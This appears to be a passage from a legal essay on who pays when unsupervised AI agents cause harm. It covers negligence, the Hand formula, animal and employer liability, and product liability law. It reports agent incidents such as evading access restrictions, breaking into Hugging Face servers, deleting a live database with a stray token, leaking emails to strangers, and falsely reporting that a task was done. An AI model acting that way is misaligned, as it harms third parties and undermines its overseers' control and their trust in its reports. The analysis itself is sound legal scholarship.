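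A negligence claim would still fail, because the tip did no damage that the law would compensate. Suppose instead that the model had invented a description, and that officers had found a man who matched it and detained him for two days. He would argue that police are supposed to follow up tips, so his detention was an ordinary result of sending a false one. Anthropic would reply that no reasonable officer detains someone on the strength of an anonymous web form. The man would have the better argument on foreseeability, but the court might decide that the officers were mostly to blame.

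The delay could be a separate ground for finding carelessness. A false tip that the sender withdraws the next morning wastes little of anyone's time, but this one stayed in the police records for 72 days before Anthropic noticed it, even though it was in a log Anthropic had kept.

On 9 October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also describes models working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour.

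Other developers can no longer say that they had no reason to expect false form submissions. Less is expected of a small deployer, because the legal standard is what a reasonable person in that position would have known. A florist isn't expected to read Anthropic's technical reports, but she should read the warnings that come with the agent she uses, and by now she has probably seen news stories about agents making things up on real websites.

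### Harm to people the agent does not work for

Both incidents happened while AI companies were testing their own models. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in conditions closer to everyday use. They set up AI agents with email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and their own cloud computers, and left them running around the clock. Some agents used Kimi K2.5 and others Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

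The agents mostly did what anyone asked unless a request looked plainly harmful. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent gave him 124 records, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the text of the emails, it sent him the text of nine that were unrelated to him.

In another case, the researchers planted made-up personal details in an agent's mailbox. The agent refused a direct request for the owner's social security number, but when asked for the emails themselves, it passed on the number along with bank and medical details. The mailbox also held a personal secret belonging to someone who had written to the owner. That person had not chosen to use the agent and could not have changed its settings.

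The agent that gave away the 124 records also agreed to keep a secret for someone who was not its owner. It had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, so it wiped its own email setup with that person's approval. It then reported that the secret was gone, but its owner checked the mailbox online and found the email still there.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They used early software that often broke down, and a person had prompted most of what the agents did. A deployer therefore cannot use the study to estimate how likely a leak is on a given night. But the study does make this kind of harm foreseeable, and it describes the harm specifically enough to suggest a precaution. An agent that takes instructions by email should not be able to send its owner's correspondence to whoever asks.

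### Reasonable care for an agent left alone

A landowner who knows that children climb into his quarry can put a fence around it. A deployer who does not know what her agent might do wrong needs precautions that work against many kinds of mistake. Suppose a furniture shop in Bristol leaves an agent to answer customers' emails overnight. Reasonable care would probably involve all five of the precautions in this table:

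| Precaution | What the shop does | Why it is not enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permissions | Lets the agent read orders and give refunds of up to £50, but not open staff files or export the customer list | The agent can still write something false or cruel in an email |
| Logging | Uses a separate program to record every message, refund and file opened | Somebody has to read the log |
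| Alerts | Sends a text message to a phone if the agent gives ten refunds in an hour or writes to an address that is not on any order | They catch only what somebody thought to measure |
| A means of stopping | Has a switch that cuts off the agent's access to email and payments | It cannot bring back an email |
| Someone on call | Pays a named employee to answer alerts and use the switch | She may be slow to wake, or ignore the tenth false alarm |

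Permissions are the most useful of these because they work when nobody is watching the agent. Listing what an agent may do is safer than listing what it may not. Anthropic's list of prohibitions left out forms, but a list of permitted actions would have stopped the model from submitting one unless forms were on it. Limits must also apply to anything the agent can find. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database used an access token that nobody had meant it to use.

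The log has to be independent of the agent, since Shapira and colleagues found agents reporting that they had finished jobs when they had not.

An alert is useful only if it arrives in time and reaches someone who understands it. The alert that led OpenAI to stop its tests came eight days after agents started running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The person on call also needs to know about earlier warnings, but OpenAI's July response team did not know about them.

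Some actions happen too fast for anyone to respond. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a system that watches for a model trying to escape from a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. The Bristol shop could do something similar, with very little inconvenience, by holding any email to a stranger until 8 a.m.

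Reasonable care depends on what the agent can do. Someone whose agent sorts holiday photographs on a backed-up laptop has little need for anyone on call. A deployer cannot defend poor precautions just by showing that everyone else in the trade takes the same ones. Abungu notes that American courts have sometimes found a whole industry's custom inadequate.

### What a precaution is worth

The standard formula for deciding how much care is enough comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about an absent employee. In January 1944 a barge broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. A tug's crew had handled the mooring lines badly, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been on board, he could have called for help in time to save it. The appeal court held that the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended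 during working hours in a busy harbour.

Judge Learned Hand explained that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss if it happened (L), and the burden of taking adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is careless if

**B < P × L**

Posner wanted courts to apply this sort of balancing to spring guns. If a precaution would remove only part of the risk, its cost should be compared with the part it removes.

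Suppose an agent that pays a company's suppliers has a 1-in-2,000 chance each night of causing a $200,000 loss to someone outside the company. The expected loss is $100 a night. A check that costs $40 a night would remove 80% of the risk, preventing $80 of expected loss. A company that leaves out the check is careless, because the check costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

The same calculation shows which precautions the company may leave out:

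| Precaution | Cost per night | Expected loss prevented per night | Careless to leave it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check | $40 | $80 | Yes |
| A more expensive check that works equally well, if it is the only one available | $90 | $80 | No |
| A second check that removes the rest of the risk | $25 | $20 | No |

But the company will rarely know P. If the real chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected loss would be $20 a night, the check would prevent only $16 of it, and the company could skip the check. A manager who says that the agent has run for three months without any trouble has shown little about the risk. At a risk of 1 in 2,000, the company has a 95% chance of getting through its first 100 nights without an accident, and even at ten times that risk it has about a 61% chance.

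At the same rate, a developer whose customers run 100,000 similar agents would see about 50 accidents every night. It can therefore estimate the risk far better, which makes Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure more serious.

The burden of a precaution is not always financial. OpenAI said that it had tightened its controls after the break-in "at the cost of research velocity", and a court would have to put some value on the delayed research. The false police tip is an easier case because Anthropic would have lost a few example tasks by blocking form submissions. Leaving forms open would therefore have been careless even if a harmful submission was quite unlikely.

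Keating rejects this kind of calculation for physical injury. He thinks avoiding harm to people should take priority over providing benefits, so someone who creates a danger must reduce it as far as reasonably possible, even if the last precautions cost more than they save. English judges consider similar factors but seldom do the arithmetic. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), the House of Lords held that a cricket club was not negligent when a ball hit a woman in the road outside, because balls had left the ground only about six times in 30 years.

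The formula also leaves some losses with the victims. A company that pays for the $40 check has taken reasonable care, but $20 of expected loss remains each night. If 1,000 companies run the same agent every night with the same check, they will cause about 37 losses of $200,000 in a year, or roughly $7.3 million. None of the companies has been negligent, so the victims must bear those losses unless the law makes someone pay without fault.

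## Liability without fault: dogs, employees and dangerous activities

There is a case for making even a careful deployer pay for the harm its agent does. The deployer chose the agent, profits from it and could have insured against accidents, while the victim may never have heard of the agent. Lawyers have proposed three existing kinds of liability without fault as models for AI agents: liability for dangerous animals, for employees, and for activities such as blasting that remain dangerous even when done well.

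### Guard dogs

A dog loose in a yard at night serves much the same purpose as a spring gun, and its owner may be just as far away. But the dog can tell the family from a stranger, and it often barks before it bites. The Court of Appeals of Tennessee (1925) sympathised with owners, since only a fierce dog is useful against thieves, but wondered how anyone could teach such a dog to "discriminate between burglars and honest people".

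Early judges let people keep guard dogs, within limits. In *Sarch v Blackburn* (1830), a dog bit a man who had come to a house on lawful business. A sign warned of the dog, but the man could not read, and he won his case. Chief Justice Tindal accepted that an owner may keep a fierce dog to protect his property, but said he may not put it where it can reach innocent people on their way to the door.

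In the New York Supreme Court case *Loomis v. Terry* (1837), a landowner's dogs attacked a boy who was trespassing with a hunting party in daylight. Justice Cowen thought the dogs would have killed him if other people had not run to help, and compared the case with the spring-gun decisions. An owner who is present can decide how much force a trespasser calls for, but an absent owner can only arrange something prudent in advance, after which "the trespasser must act at his peril".

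This gave absent owners more latitude than the rule for owners who were present. A landowner could not lawfully maul a trespasser himself, but Cowen thought a watchdog "properly and honestly kept" might sometimes do so without making its owner liable. The owner in *Loomis v. Terry* lost because he had no such excuse. He gave no warning and did not restrain the dog, and his claim that he had already sold it showed that he did not need it. Sixty years later another New York court excused an owner who had chained two dogs in a narrow passage behind an empty summer house, according to LexPlug's *Woodbridge v. Marks*.

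Britain later came close to banning businesses from leaving guard dogs to act on their own judgement. The Guard Dogs Act 1975 requires a handler to be present and in control of any guard dog on commercial premises, unless the dog is secured.

### Wild animals and known biters

Under the common law, anyone who kept a wild animal such as a tiger was liable for the harm it did, even if the keeper was not at fault. A dog's owner was liable without fault only if he knew that the dog was dangerous.

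*Muller v. McKesson* (1878) shows how strict the second rule could be. A chemical factory in Brooklyn kept a Siberian bloodhound that, according to the man who sold it, "bit everybody". An engineer let the dog loose at night and was supposed to tell the night watchman when he did. One morning he gave no warning, and the dog attacked the watchman from behind as he came back from opening the gate. The owners blamed the engineer. New York's highest court held that it didn't matter who had been careless, because the owners' wrong was keeping a dog they knew to be savage. They could have escaped liability only if the watchman had knowingly brought the injury on himself, as the nut-gatherer did in *Ilott v Wilkes*.

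In England, the *Animals Act 1971* replaced the common-law rules. A dangerous species is one that people do not commonly domesticate in the British Islands and whose adults are likely to do severe damage unless restrained. The keeper of such an animal is liable for any damage it does, with a few exceptions. For other animals, the victim must show that:

- the damage was of a kind the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe;
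- this was due to characteristics that are unusual in the species, or that normally appear only at particular times or in particular circumstances; and
- the keeper knew about those characteristics.

A trespasser cannot recover under these rules if it was reasonable to keep the animal there as a guard.

The Act does not cover software, but Krook considers a similar statute for AI agents. A user who knew that an agent was dangerous and lost control of it would be liable for what it did next. But Krook notes that if agents misbehave rarely and at random, a user can hardly know that hers is dangerous.

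In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), something frightened three horses, which broke out of a properly fenced field and ran onto a main road, where one hit a car. The House of Lords held the owners liable by three votes to two. The owners knew that horses, though usually placid, stampede when badly frightened. Deployers likewise know that agents sometimes go wrong when they meet something unusual, which suggests that they might be strictly liable too. But if that knowledge were enough, almost every deployer would be strictly liable for almost every accident, and the law would no longer distinguish safe agents from those known to be dangerous.

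Making liability depend on knowledge also gives people a reason not to learn about dangers. From 2006, people harmed by a domestic animal in New York could not sue for negligence, and had to show that the owner knew or should have known it was dangerous. The New York Court of Appeals abandoned that restriction in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), a case about a dog that bit a postal carrier. The judges criticized the restriction for giving owners little reason to learn about their animals' tendencies. Victims may now rely on strict liability, negligence or both. A deployer liable only for dangers it actually knew about would similarly have a reason not to read its agent's logs.

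### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Josh Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard have used the law of dogs to classify AI systems by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far they answer to a responsible person or organisation. The examples below come from the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) and Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*.

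| | Someone can be held accountable | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot, which told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients a hospital treats first | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

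The framework is useful because strict liability achieves nothing if there is nobody to sue, but it is less useful for deciding when a dog's owner should be liable. Under the old rules, a bite victim also had to show that the owner knew the dog was dangerous.

Some of the examples are doubtful too. Weinstock's example of a fox is a coding agent that spread false rumours about a software maintainer who had rejected its work, and he describes it as having no owner. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes what appears to be the same incident, but says the agent had an operator, who gave it broad freedom and did not read the post before it went out. Farrar presents the Hugging Face break-in as a version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI ran those agents and admitted it. In both cases somebody had lost control or wasn't watching, but the agents still had owners, as a dog does when it slips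 its lead.

Under the *Animals Act 1971*, a person who loses an animal remains its keeper until someone else takes it over. The same rule for AI would cover what Weinstock calls stray dogs, agents that someone set running for a task long ago and then forgot. Far fewer agents would then be without a keeper.

Liability without fault would not help a victim who cannot trace the agent to anyone. Weinstock imagines thousands of layers of agents giving each other work until no link to a person remains. He suggests giving agents the equivalent of a dog collar, so that a bank's website could turn away any agent that did not identify its owner. He also suggests letting people sue an agent as they can sue a corporation, but a victim who won could collect only the money the agent holds.

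### What employers pay for

An employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job, however carefully the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee. English courts ask whether the relationship was employment or something close to it, and whether the wrongful act was closely connected with what the employee was authorised to do. American courts ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment. The usual justification is that the business benefits from the work and can spread the cost of accidents through insurance and prices, whereas the employee often cannot pay.

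An employer is not liable for everything an employee does during working hours. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a case about a cart that knocked down a pedestrian, Baron Parke explained that a master is liable if his servant makes a detour while on the master's business, but not if the servant is on "a frolic of his own". The UK Supreme Court applied this idea in 2020, after an auditor at the supermarket Morrisons put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. It held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable, because the auditor was pursuing a personal vendetta against the company.

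Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, proposes holding people liable for the AI that works for them, as employers are liable for their employees. Suing the AI is pointless, since it has no money and cannot be deterred, and she argues that victims can do little to protect themselves. The person the AI works for can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. She thinks that rival comparisons, including the one with animals, also amount to making a human pay for harm done by something that cannot pay.

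The main legal objection is that vicarious liability depends on somebody else being liable first. A van driver who carelessly hits a cyclist has committed a tort, and the cyclist can sue both him and his employer. An AI agent owes nobody a duty, so it has no liability to pass on. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that AI systems are not agents in the legal sense, and cites an American Restatement of 2006 under which a computer program cannot be one. It also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who finds the comparison "actively unhelpful" for systems beyond their users' control because it presumes that the AI itself bears some responsibility. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also opposes applying agency law directly, but uses it as a guide to the problems that designers should prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority.

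The objection is right about current doctrine, but a legislature could change that by making the deployer liable whenever the agent does something that would be a tort if an employee did it. Ayres and Balkin's principle that replacing a person with software should not lower anyone's duty of care supports such a rule. The victim would not have to prove that the deployer was at fault, but she would still have to show that the agent's conduct fell below the standard expected of a person. She would therefore get nothing for a mistake that a careful employee might also have made.

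### An agent on a frolic

Yao adapts the frolic exception to agents that drift away from their task. When an agent replaces its user's goal with another, it is on a "computational frolic". The user is no longer liable, and the developer becomes strictly liable for having built a system that could abandon its task without checking with anyone. To decide whether that has happened, a court would look in the agent's log for the answers to four questions:

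1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of recorded sub-goals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent do something high-risk, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, without asking for confirmation?

The second question matters most. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, and eventually spent nearly €4,000 to attend. Nobody had authorised the sponsorship, but it was a way of getting him to Davos, so it was not drift under Yao's test.

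Yao compares such a case to hiring an independent contractor. The client is generally not liable for the methods the contractor chooses, so liability may instead fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent negotiate without a spending limit.

The comparison with a frolic is weak because an agent that drifts has no purpose of its own. It seemed unfair to make Morrisons pay for what its auditor did because he was pursuing a private aim. A drifting agent has malfunctioned while doing the deployer's work, and a factory owner cannot escape liability for a malfunctioning machine by arguing that it was acting for itself. A better reason to make the developer pay is that the developer can change the design. That is persuasive when the user is a consumer like Heyneman, but less so when a large company has set the permissions itself.

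The contractor comparison also favours users who give vague instructions, since they control less of what the agent does. Yao partly addresses this by treating it as negligent to knowingly give an agent blanket authority. He would also let courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging, who is often the defendant.

### Reservoirs, explosives and advanced AI

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors failed to seal some old mine shafts underneath, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay, even though he had not been careless himself. Under the rule from the case, someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in at his peril. The House of Lords limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

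The rule fits AI agents badly in England. In *Transco v Stockport* (2003), the House of Lords confined it to exceptionally dangerous and unusual uses of land, and to claims by people with an interest in the land affected. It does not cover personal injury, and an email sent by an agent has little in common with water escaping from a reservoir.

American law is more flexible. Under the second Restatement, courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering six factors:

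- how high the risk of harm is;
- how serious the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how common the activity is;
- whether it is suited to the place; and
- whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

The third Restatement of Torts reduces the test for abnormally dangerous activities to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting with explosives is the standard example, since it exposes neighbours to an unusual danger that they don't impose on the blaster.

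Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous activities. Nobody knows how to make the most capable systems reliably do what people want, so even a careful developer may create a serious risk. He would also allow punitive damages when an accident shows that a developer risked something far worse. A lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late, because no company could pay for the damage.

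The obvious objection to treating the use of agents as abnormally dangerous is that most people use them for ordinary things. An activity that anyone can take up for $20 a month is hard to call uncommon, and an agent that books hotels is unlikely to injure anybody. Courts have generally refused to treat driving as abnormally dangerous because almost everyone does it, even though it kills far more people than blasting.

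But this answers a broader proposal than Weil's. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, even if millions of people use the results. Testing how well such a model can hack with its safeguards off is rarer still, and a better candidate for strict liability than shopping by agents. But the Hugging Face break-in is weak evidence that reasonable care cannot remove the risk, because OpenAI restarted the tests after warning signs. The damage was also mostly to data and working time, whereas the Restatement is about physical harm.

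### A cancelled hospital order

Suppose a company in Ohio buys supplies for forty hospitals and leaves an agent running overnight to cancel duplicate orders. The company supervises the agent well. A second program must confirm that an order is a duplicate, a separate log records every cancellation, and an employee on call can reverse mistakes.

One night the agent finds two orders for the packs that surgeons use to repair detached retinas. The orders differ only in their reference numbers, but both are genuine. The agent cancels one and the second program agrees. By the time the employee on call notices at 5 a.m., the supplier has promised the packs to someone else. The hospital postpones an operation for four days, and the patient loses most of the sight in one eye. She sues the purchasing company, with which she has no contract.

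| Approach | What she must show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less than reasonable care | She loses |
| Animals, by analogy | The company knew this agent tended to make such mistakes | She loses if this was the first one, but wins if the log showed others |
| Employees, by analogy | A clerk who did the same thing would have been negligent | She probably wins |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Ordering supplies creates a highly significant risk even with care, and is uncommon | She loses |

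The first result assumes that the company owed her a duty and had taken every precaution worth its cost under the Hand formula. If so, its good supervision is a complete defence.

If the law treated agents like animals, the company's knowledge would matter more than its precautions. If the agent had wrongly cancelled three surgical orders in the spring, adding the second program afterwards would not protect the company, just as a new chain would not have protected the owners of the Brooklyn bloodhound. Under the reasoning in *Mirvahedy*, she might win even if this was the agent's first mistake, because everybody knows that agents can confuse things that look alike.

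The employee analogy gives the most sensible result. A careful clerk who saw two orders for urgent surgical packs would have telephoned the hospital before cancelling either, so the patient could have recovered damages if a clerk had cancelled one without calling. She should not lose that claim because the company used a cheaper AI agent instead. But if the hospital had mistakenly marked one order as a duplicate, a careful clerk might also have cancelled it, and the patient's claim would fail.

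The company could not escape liability by calling the cancellation a frolic, since cancelling duplicates was the agent's job. Yao's test leads to the same conclusion, because the log connects the cancellation to the goal and the agent had permission to make it. A court that followed Yao might hold the company liable for leaving out a confirmation step, since the cancellation affected an outsider, was hard to reverse and was not confirmed by anyone. If the agent had cancelled the packs to free up money for computing power that nobody had asked for, that would be drift, and the patient's claim would be against the developer.

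### Careful use and how much use

Negligence and strict liability can lead companies to take the same care but deploy agents to different extents. The supplier-payment agent in the earlier example caused outsiders an expected loss of $100 a night, or $20 with a check that cost $40. Suppose the agent also saves the company $55 a night in staff time.

Under negligence, the company buys the check and still gains $15 a night. It owes nothing for the remaining $20 of harm, so it runs the agent every night, even though the victims lose more than the company gains.

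Under strict liability, the company still buys the check but must also pay the remaining $20, so it loses an average of $5 on an ordinary night. It will use the agent only when the saving is larger, for example at the end of the month, when the company saves $90 and comes out $30 ahead.

Lior relies on this when she argues that the person an AI works for is best placed to choose the right level of activity. A court applying negligence could in theory decide that running the agent on a quiet night was careless in itself, but judges and juries examine how someone did something much more readily than how often they did it.

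Strict liability can also discourage companies from using beneficial agents. If an agent's work benefits people who pay nothing for it, a company that bears all the losses but receives only part of the benefit may switch it off when everyone would be better off with it on. Strict liability for agents can also remove the liability savings from replacing human workers with an agent that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose clerks wrongly cancel twice as many hospital orders as the agent, but half of their mistakes are ones that a careful person could have made. The company pays only for the other half, so it pays as much for the clerks' mistakes as it would for the agent's under strict liability. If it goes back to using clerks, patients suffer twice as many wrongly cancelled orders.

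## How liability is divided among developers, deployers and users

Marvin Katko sued the Brineys over the shotgun in their farmhouse, but he did not sue its manufacturer. The gun worked properly, and the Brineys alone decided where to point it and how to rig the trigger. But an AI agent usually has a developer, a deployer and a user, and often a separate company builds the tool that turns the model into an agent. Any of them can make an accident more likely, so a court may have to divide one loss among several defendants.

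### Who controlled what at PocketOS

The agent that used a stray access token to delete PocketOS's live database came from Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude. At least four organisations could have influenced what happened:

| Organisation | What it controlled | A precaution open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, developer of the model | How Claude tends to react when it meets an obstacle | Train it to stop and ask instead of looking for another way in |
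| Cursor, maker of the tool | Which commands the agent can run, and which need approval | Require a person to confirm any deletion |
| The cloud host | What a single token can do | Delay deletions for a day so that customers can cancel them |
| PocketOS, deployer and user | Where it kept the token, and what it asked the agent to do | Keep tokens for the live system away from the test copy |

Any one of these precautions might have saved the database. In tort law a loss can have several legal causes, so it would be no defence for one organisation to show that the accident would not have happened if another had done more. The dispute would be about which organisations had been careless, and how careless.

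PocketOS was both a deployer and a victim. If it sued Cursor, its own carelessness with the token could reduce its damages. Its customers, the car rental businesses, had no part in choosing the agent. A rental business that lost its weekend bookings would probably claim against PocketOS, with which it had a contract, and PocketOS would then try to recover the money from its suppliers. Software contracts often cap what a supplier has to pay, so a small company like PocketOS can owe its customers far more than it can recover from its suppliers.

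### When the maker of a product pays

Product liability makes manufacturers compensate people harmed by defective products. Its modern American form began with *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), in which a wooden wheel collapsed and injured a driver who had bought his car from a dealer. New York's highest court let him sue Buick, although he had no contract with it and another company had made the wheel. The court reasoned that Buick had sold the finished car and should have inspected its parts. On that reasoning, the maker of an AI tool could not escape a claim just because it had bought the model from another company.

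MacPherson had to prove carelessness. American courts later made manufacturers liable for many defects even if they had been careful.

A product can be defective in three ways. A manufacturing defect makes one item different from the rest, like a shotgun with a cracked barrel. A design defect makes every item more dangerous than it needs to be. A warning defect is the maker's failure to warn people about a risk. The Brineys' shotgun had none of these defects, since it fired when something pulled the trigger. If it had gone off by itself in a cupboard, the manufacturer would have been the obvious defendant.

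Most product liability claims about AI agents will allege a defective design, and in many states the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. PocketOS could propose a tool that always asks before deleting a database. Cursor might reply that programmers switch off tools that keep interrupting them, but that objection is weak because the tool would ask only before doing something irreversible.

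A manufacturer is generally not responsible if someone later alters the product in a way the manufacturer could not have foreseen. Giving an agent passwords, files and instructions hardly counts as such an alteration, because that is how people are meant to use it. Even turning off the approval step may not count if the manufacturer provided that option.

It is less clear whether American courts will treat an agent as a product, since they developed product liability rules for physical goods. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a child's suicide. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the court accepted that the app could be a product and that the claims concerned its design, not the ideas it expressed. The ruling did not establish that the chatbot was defective.

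The type of loss can also defeat a claim. Product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to property other than the product itself. If a business has lost only money, American courts usually limit it to claims under its contracts. Lost data falls somewhere between property damage and purely financial loss.

### The EU's new directive

Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), software is a product whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud. The directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

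The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Until a country has done so, an injured person there cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. Products already on sale by that date stay under the 1985 rules, but an update that substantially changes an agent can bring it under the new ones.

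An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to prove otherwise.

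The maker of a defective component is liable along with the maker of the finished product, and software can be a component. A model developer and a toolmaker could therefore each be liable to the same victim for the full amount.

PocketOS could not claim under the directive, because only individuals can, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. If an agent wipes a woman's family photographs, she may have a claim. The roofer whom an agent falsely accused of cheating has no claim, because he lost only work and reputation.

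The directive also applies mainly to manufacturers. A deployer counts as one only if it substantially modifies the product outside the original manufacturer's control. Otherwise, a victim suing the deployer has to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused the AI's behavior. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. As a result, a person injured by a badly supervised agent may find it easier to win a claim against its developer than against its deployer.

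### Three American bills

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals on who should pay for harm done by AI, but none is law. Any bill that has not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

The oldest of these proposals is the *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

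| | AI LEAD Act | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation, distress | Hacking by agents | Harm caused by agents |
| When the developer pays | Careless design or warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a dangerous defect | Reckless design | Even if it took reasonable care |
| When the deployer or user pays | Substantial modification or intentional misuse, or if the developer cannot be made to pay | Reckless deployment | The draft is aimed at developers |
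| Criminal penalties | No | Yes | Not part of the announced proposal |

Section 101 of the AI LEAD Act gives a claimant four grounds for suing a developer. Three are careless design, inadequate warnings and a broken express promise. The fourth, which applies even to a careful developer, is that the product was in "a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when the developer sold or distributed it. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) points out that there is no separate claim for manufacturing defects, but this should rarely matter for software, because copies are normally identical.

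Two other provisions deal with problems typical of agents. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not argue that an unplanned ability was outside the design. In a claim for careless design, the court may infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause, without proof of exactly what went wrong. This rule closely resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan recommends.

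Deployers face less liability than developers. Section 102 makes a deployer liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. Leaving an access token where an agent can find it meets neither condition. State negligence law would still apply to a careless deployer, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict. The bill has no separate category for users, since its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses an AI system for personal purposes.

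Section 201 would make a contract term unenforceable if it waived a deployer's rights against the developer or unreasonably limited the developer's liability. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI regulation, would similarly cancel contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto other businesses. This would protect small companies that have to accept whatever terms they are offered.

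But PocketOS might be unable to use section 201. Section 301 allows suits by the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. It does not clearly include companies, although the headings of sections 101 and 102 refer to harm to a "business or consumer".

Under Section 302, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay whatever the developer would have owed, and can then try to recover it from the developer. This would help someone harmed by an agent built on a foreign company's model. If the developer is in court and can pay, a deployer that has not modified or misused the system can have the claim against it dismissed. The bill does not make the developer pay what a missing deployer would have owed.

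The Hawley–Murphy bill is narrower but includes criminal penalties. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He also wanted to make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to users who deploy agents to commit crimes. In Stanciuc's description, developers would instead be liable for failing to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills, which could cover a developer that was careless but not reckless. Both standards would reduce the gap left by the federal hacking law, which requires intent, but neither would help the roofer or the patient whose surgical packs an agent cancelled, because nobody was hacked in those cases.

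Trahan's draft comes closest to liability without fault. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue them. That would help a third party who cannot find out what went wrong inside a model. But some accidents are easiest for the deployer to prevent, and at PocketOS, moving one token might have prevented the harm. Unless a developer can recover part of what it pays from a careless deployer, the deployer has less reason to take such precautions.

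### The White House position

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, also thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

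The administration has also put some informal pressure on companies. On 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that Trump called "morally binding". On 9 October, his new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but Eastland notes that it did not specify the consequences for failing to do so.

A respectable argument for relying on the courts is that judges can respond to accidents no legislator predicted, as they did when spring guns shot people. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the Senate hearing on agent hacking that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations. But he also encouraged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, Roll Call reports.

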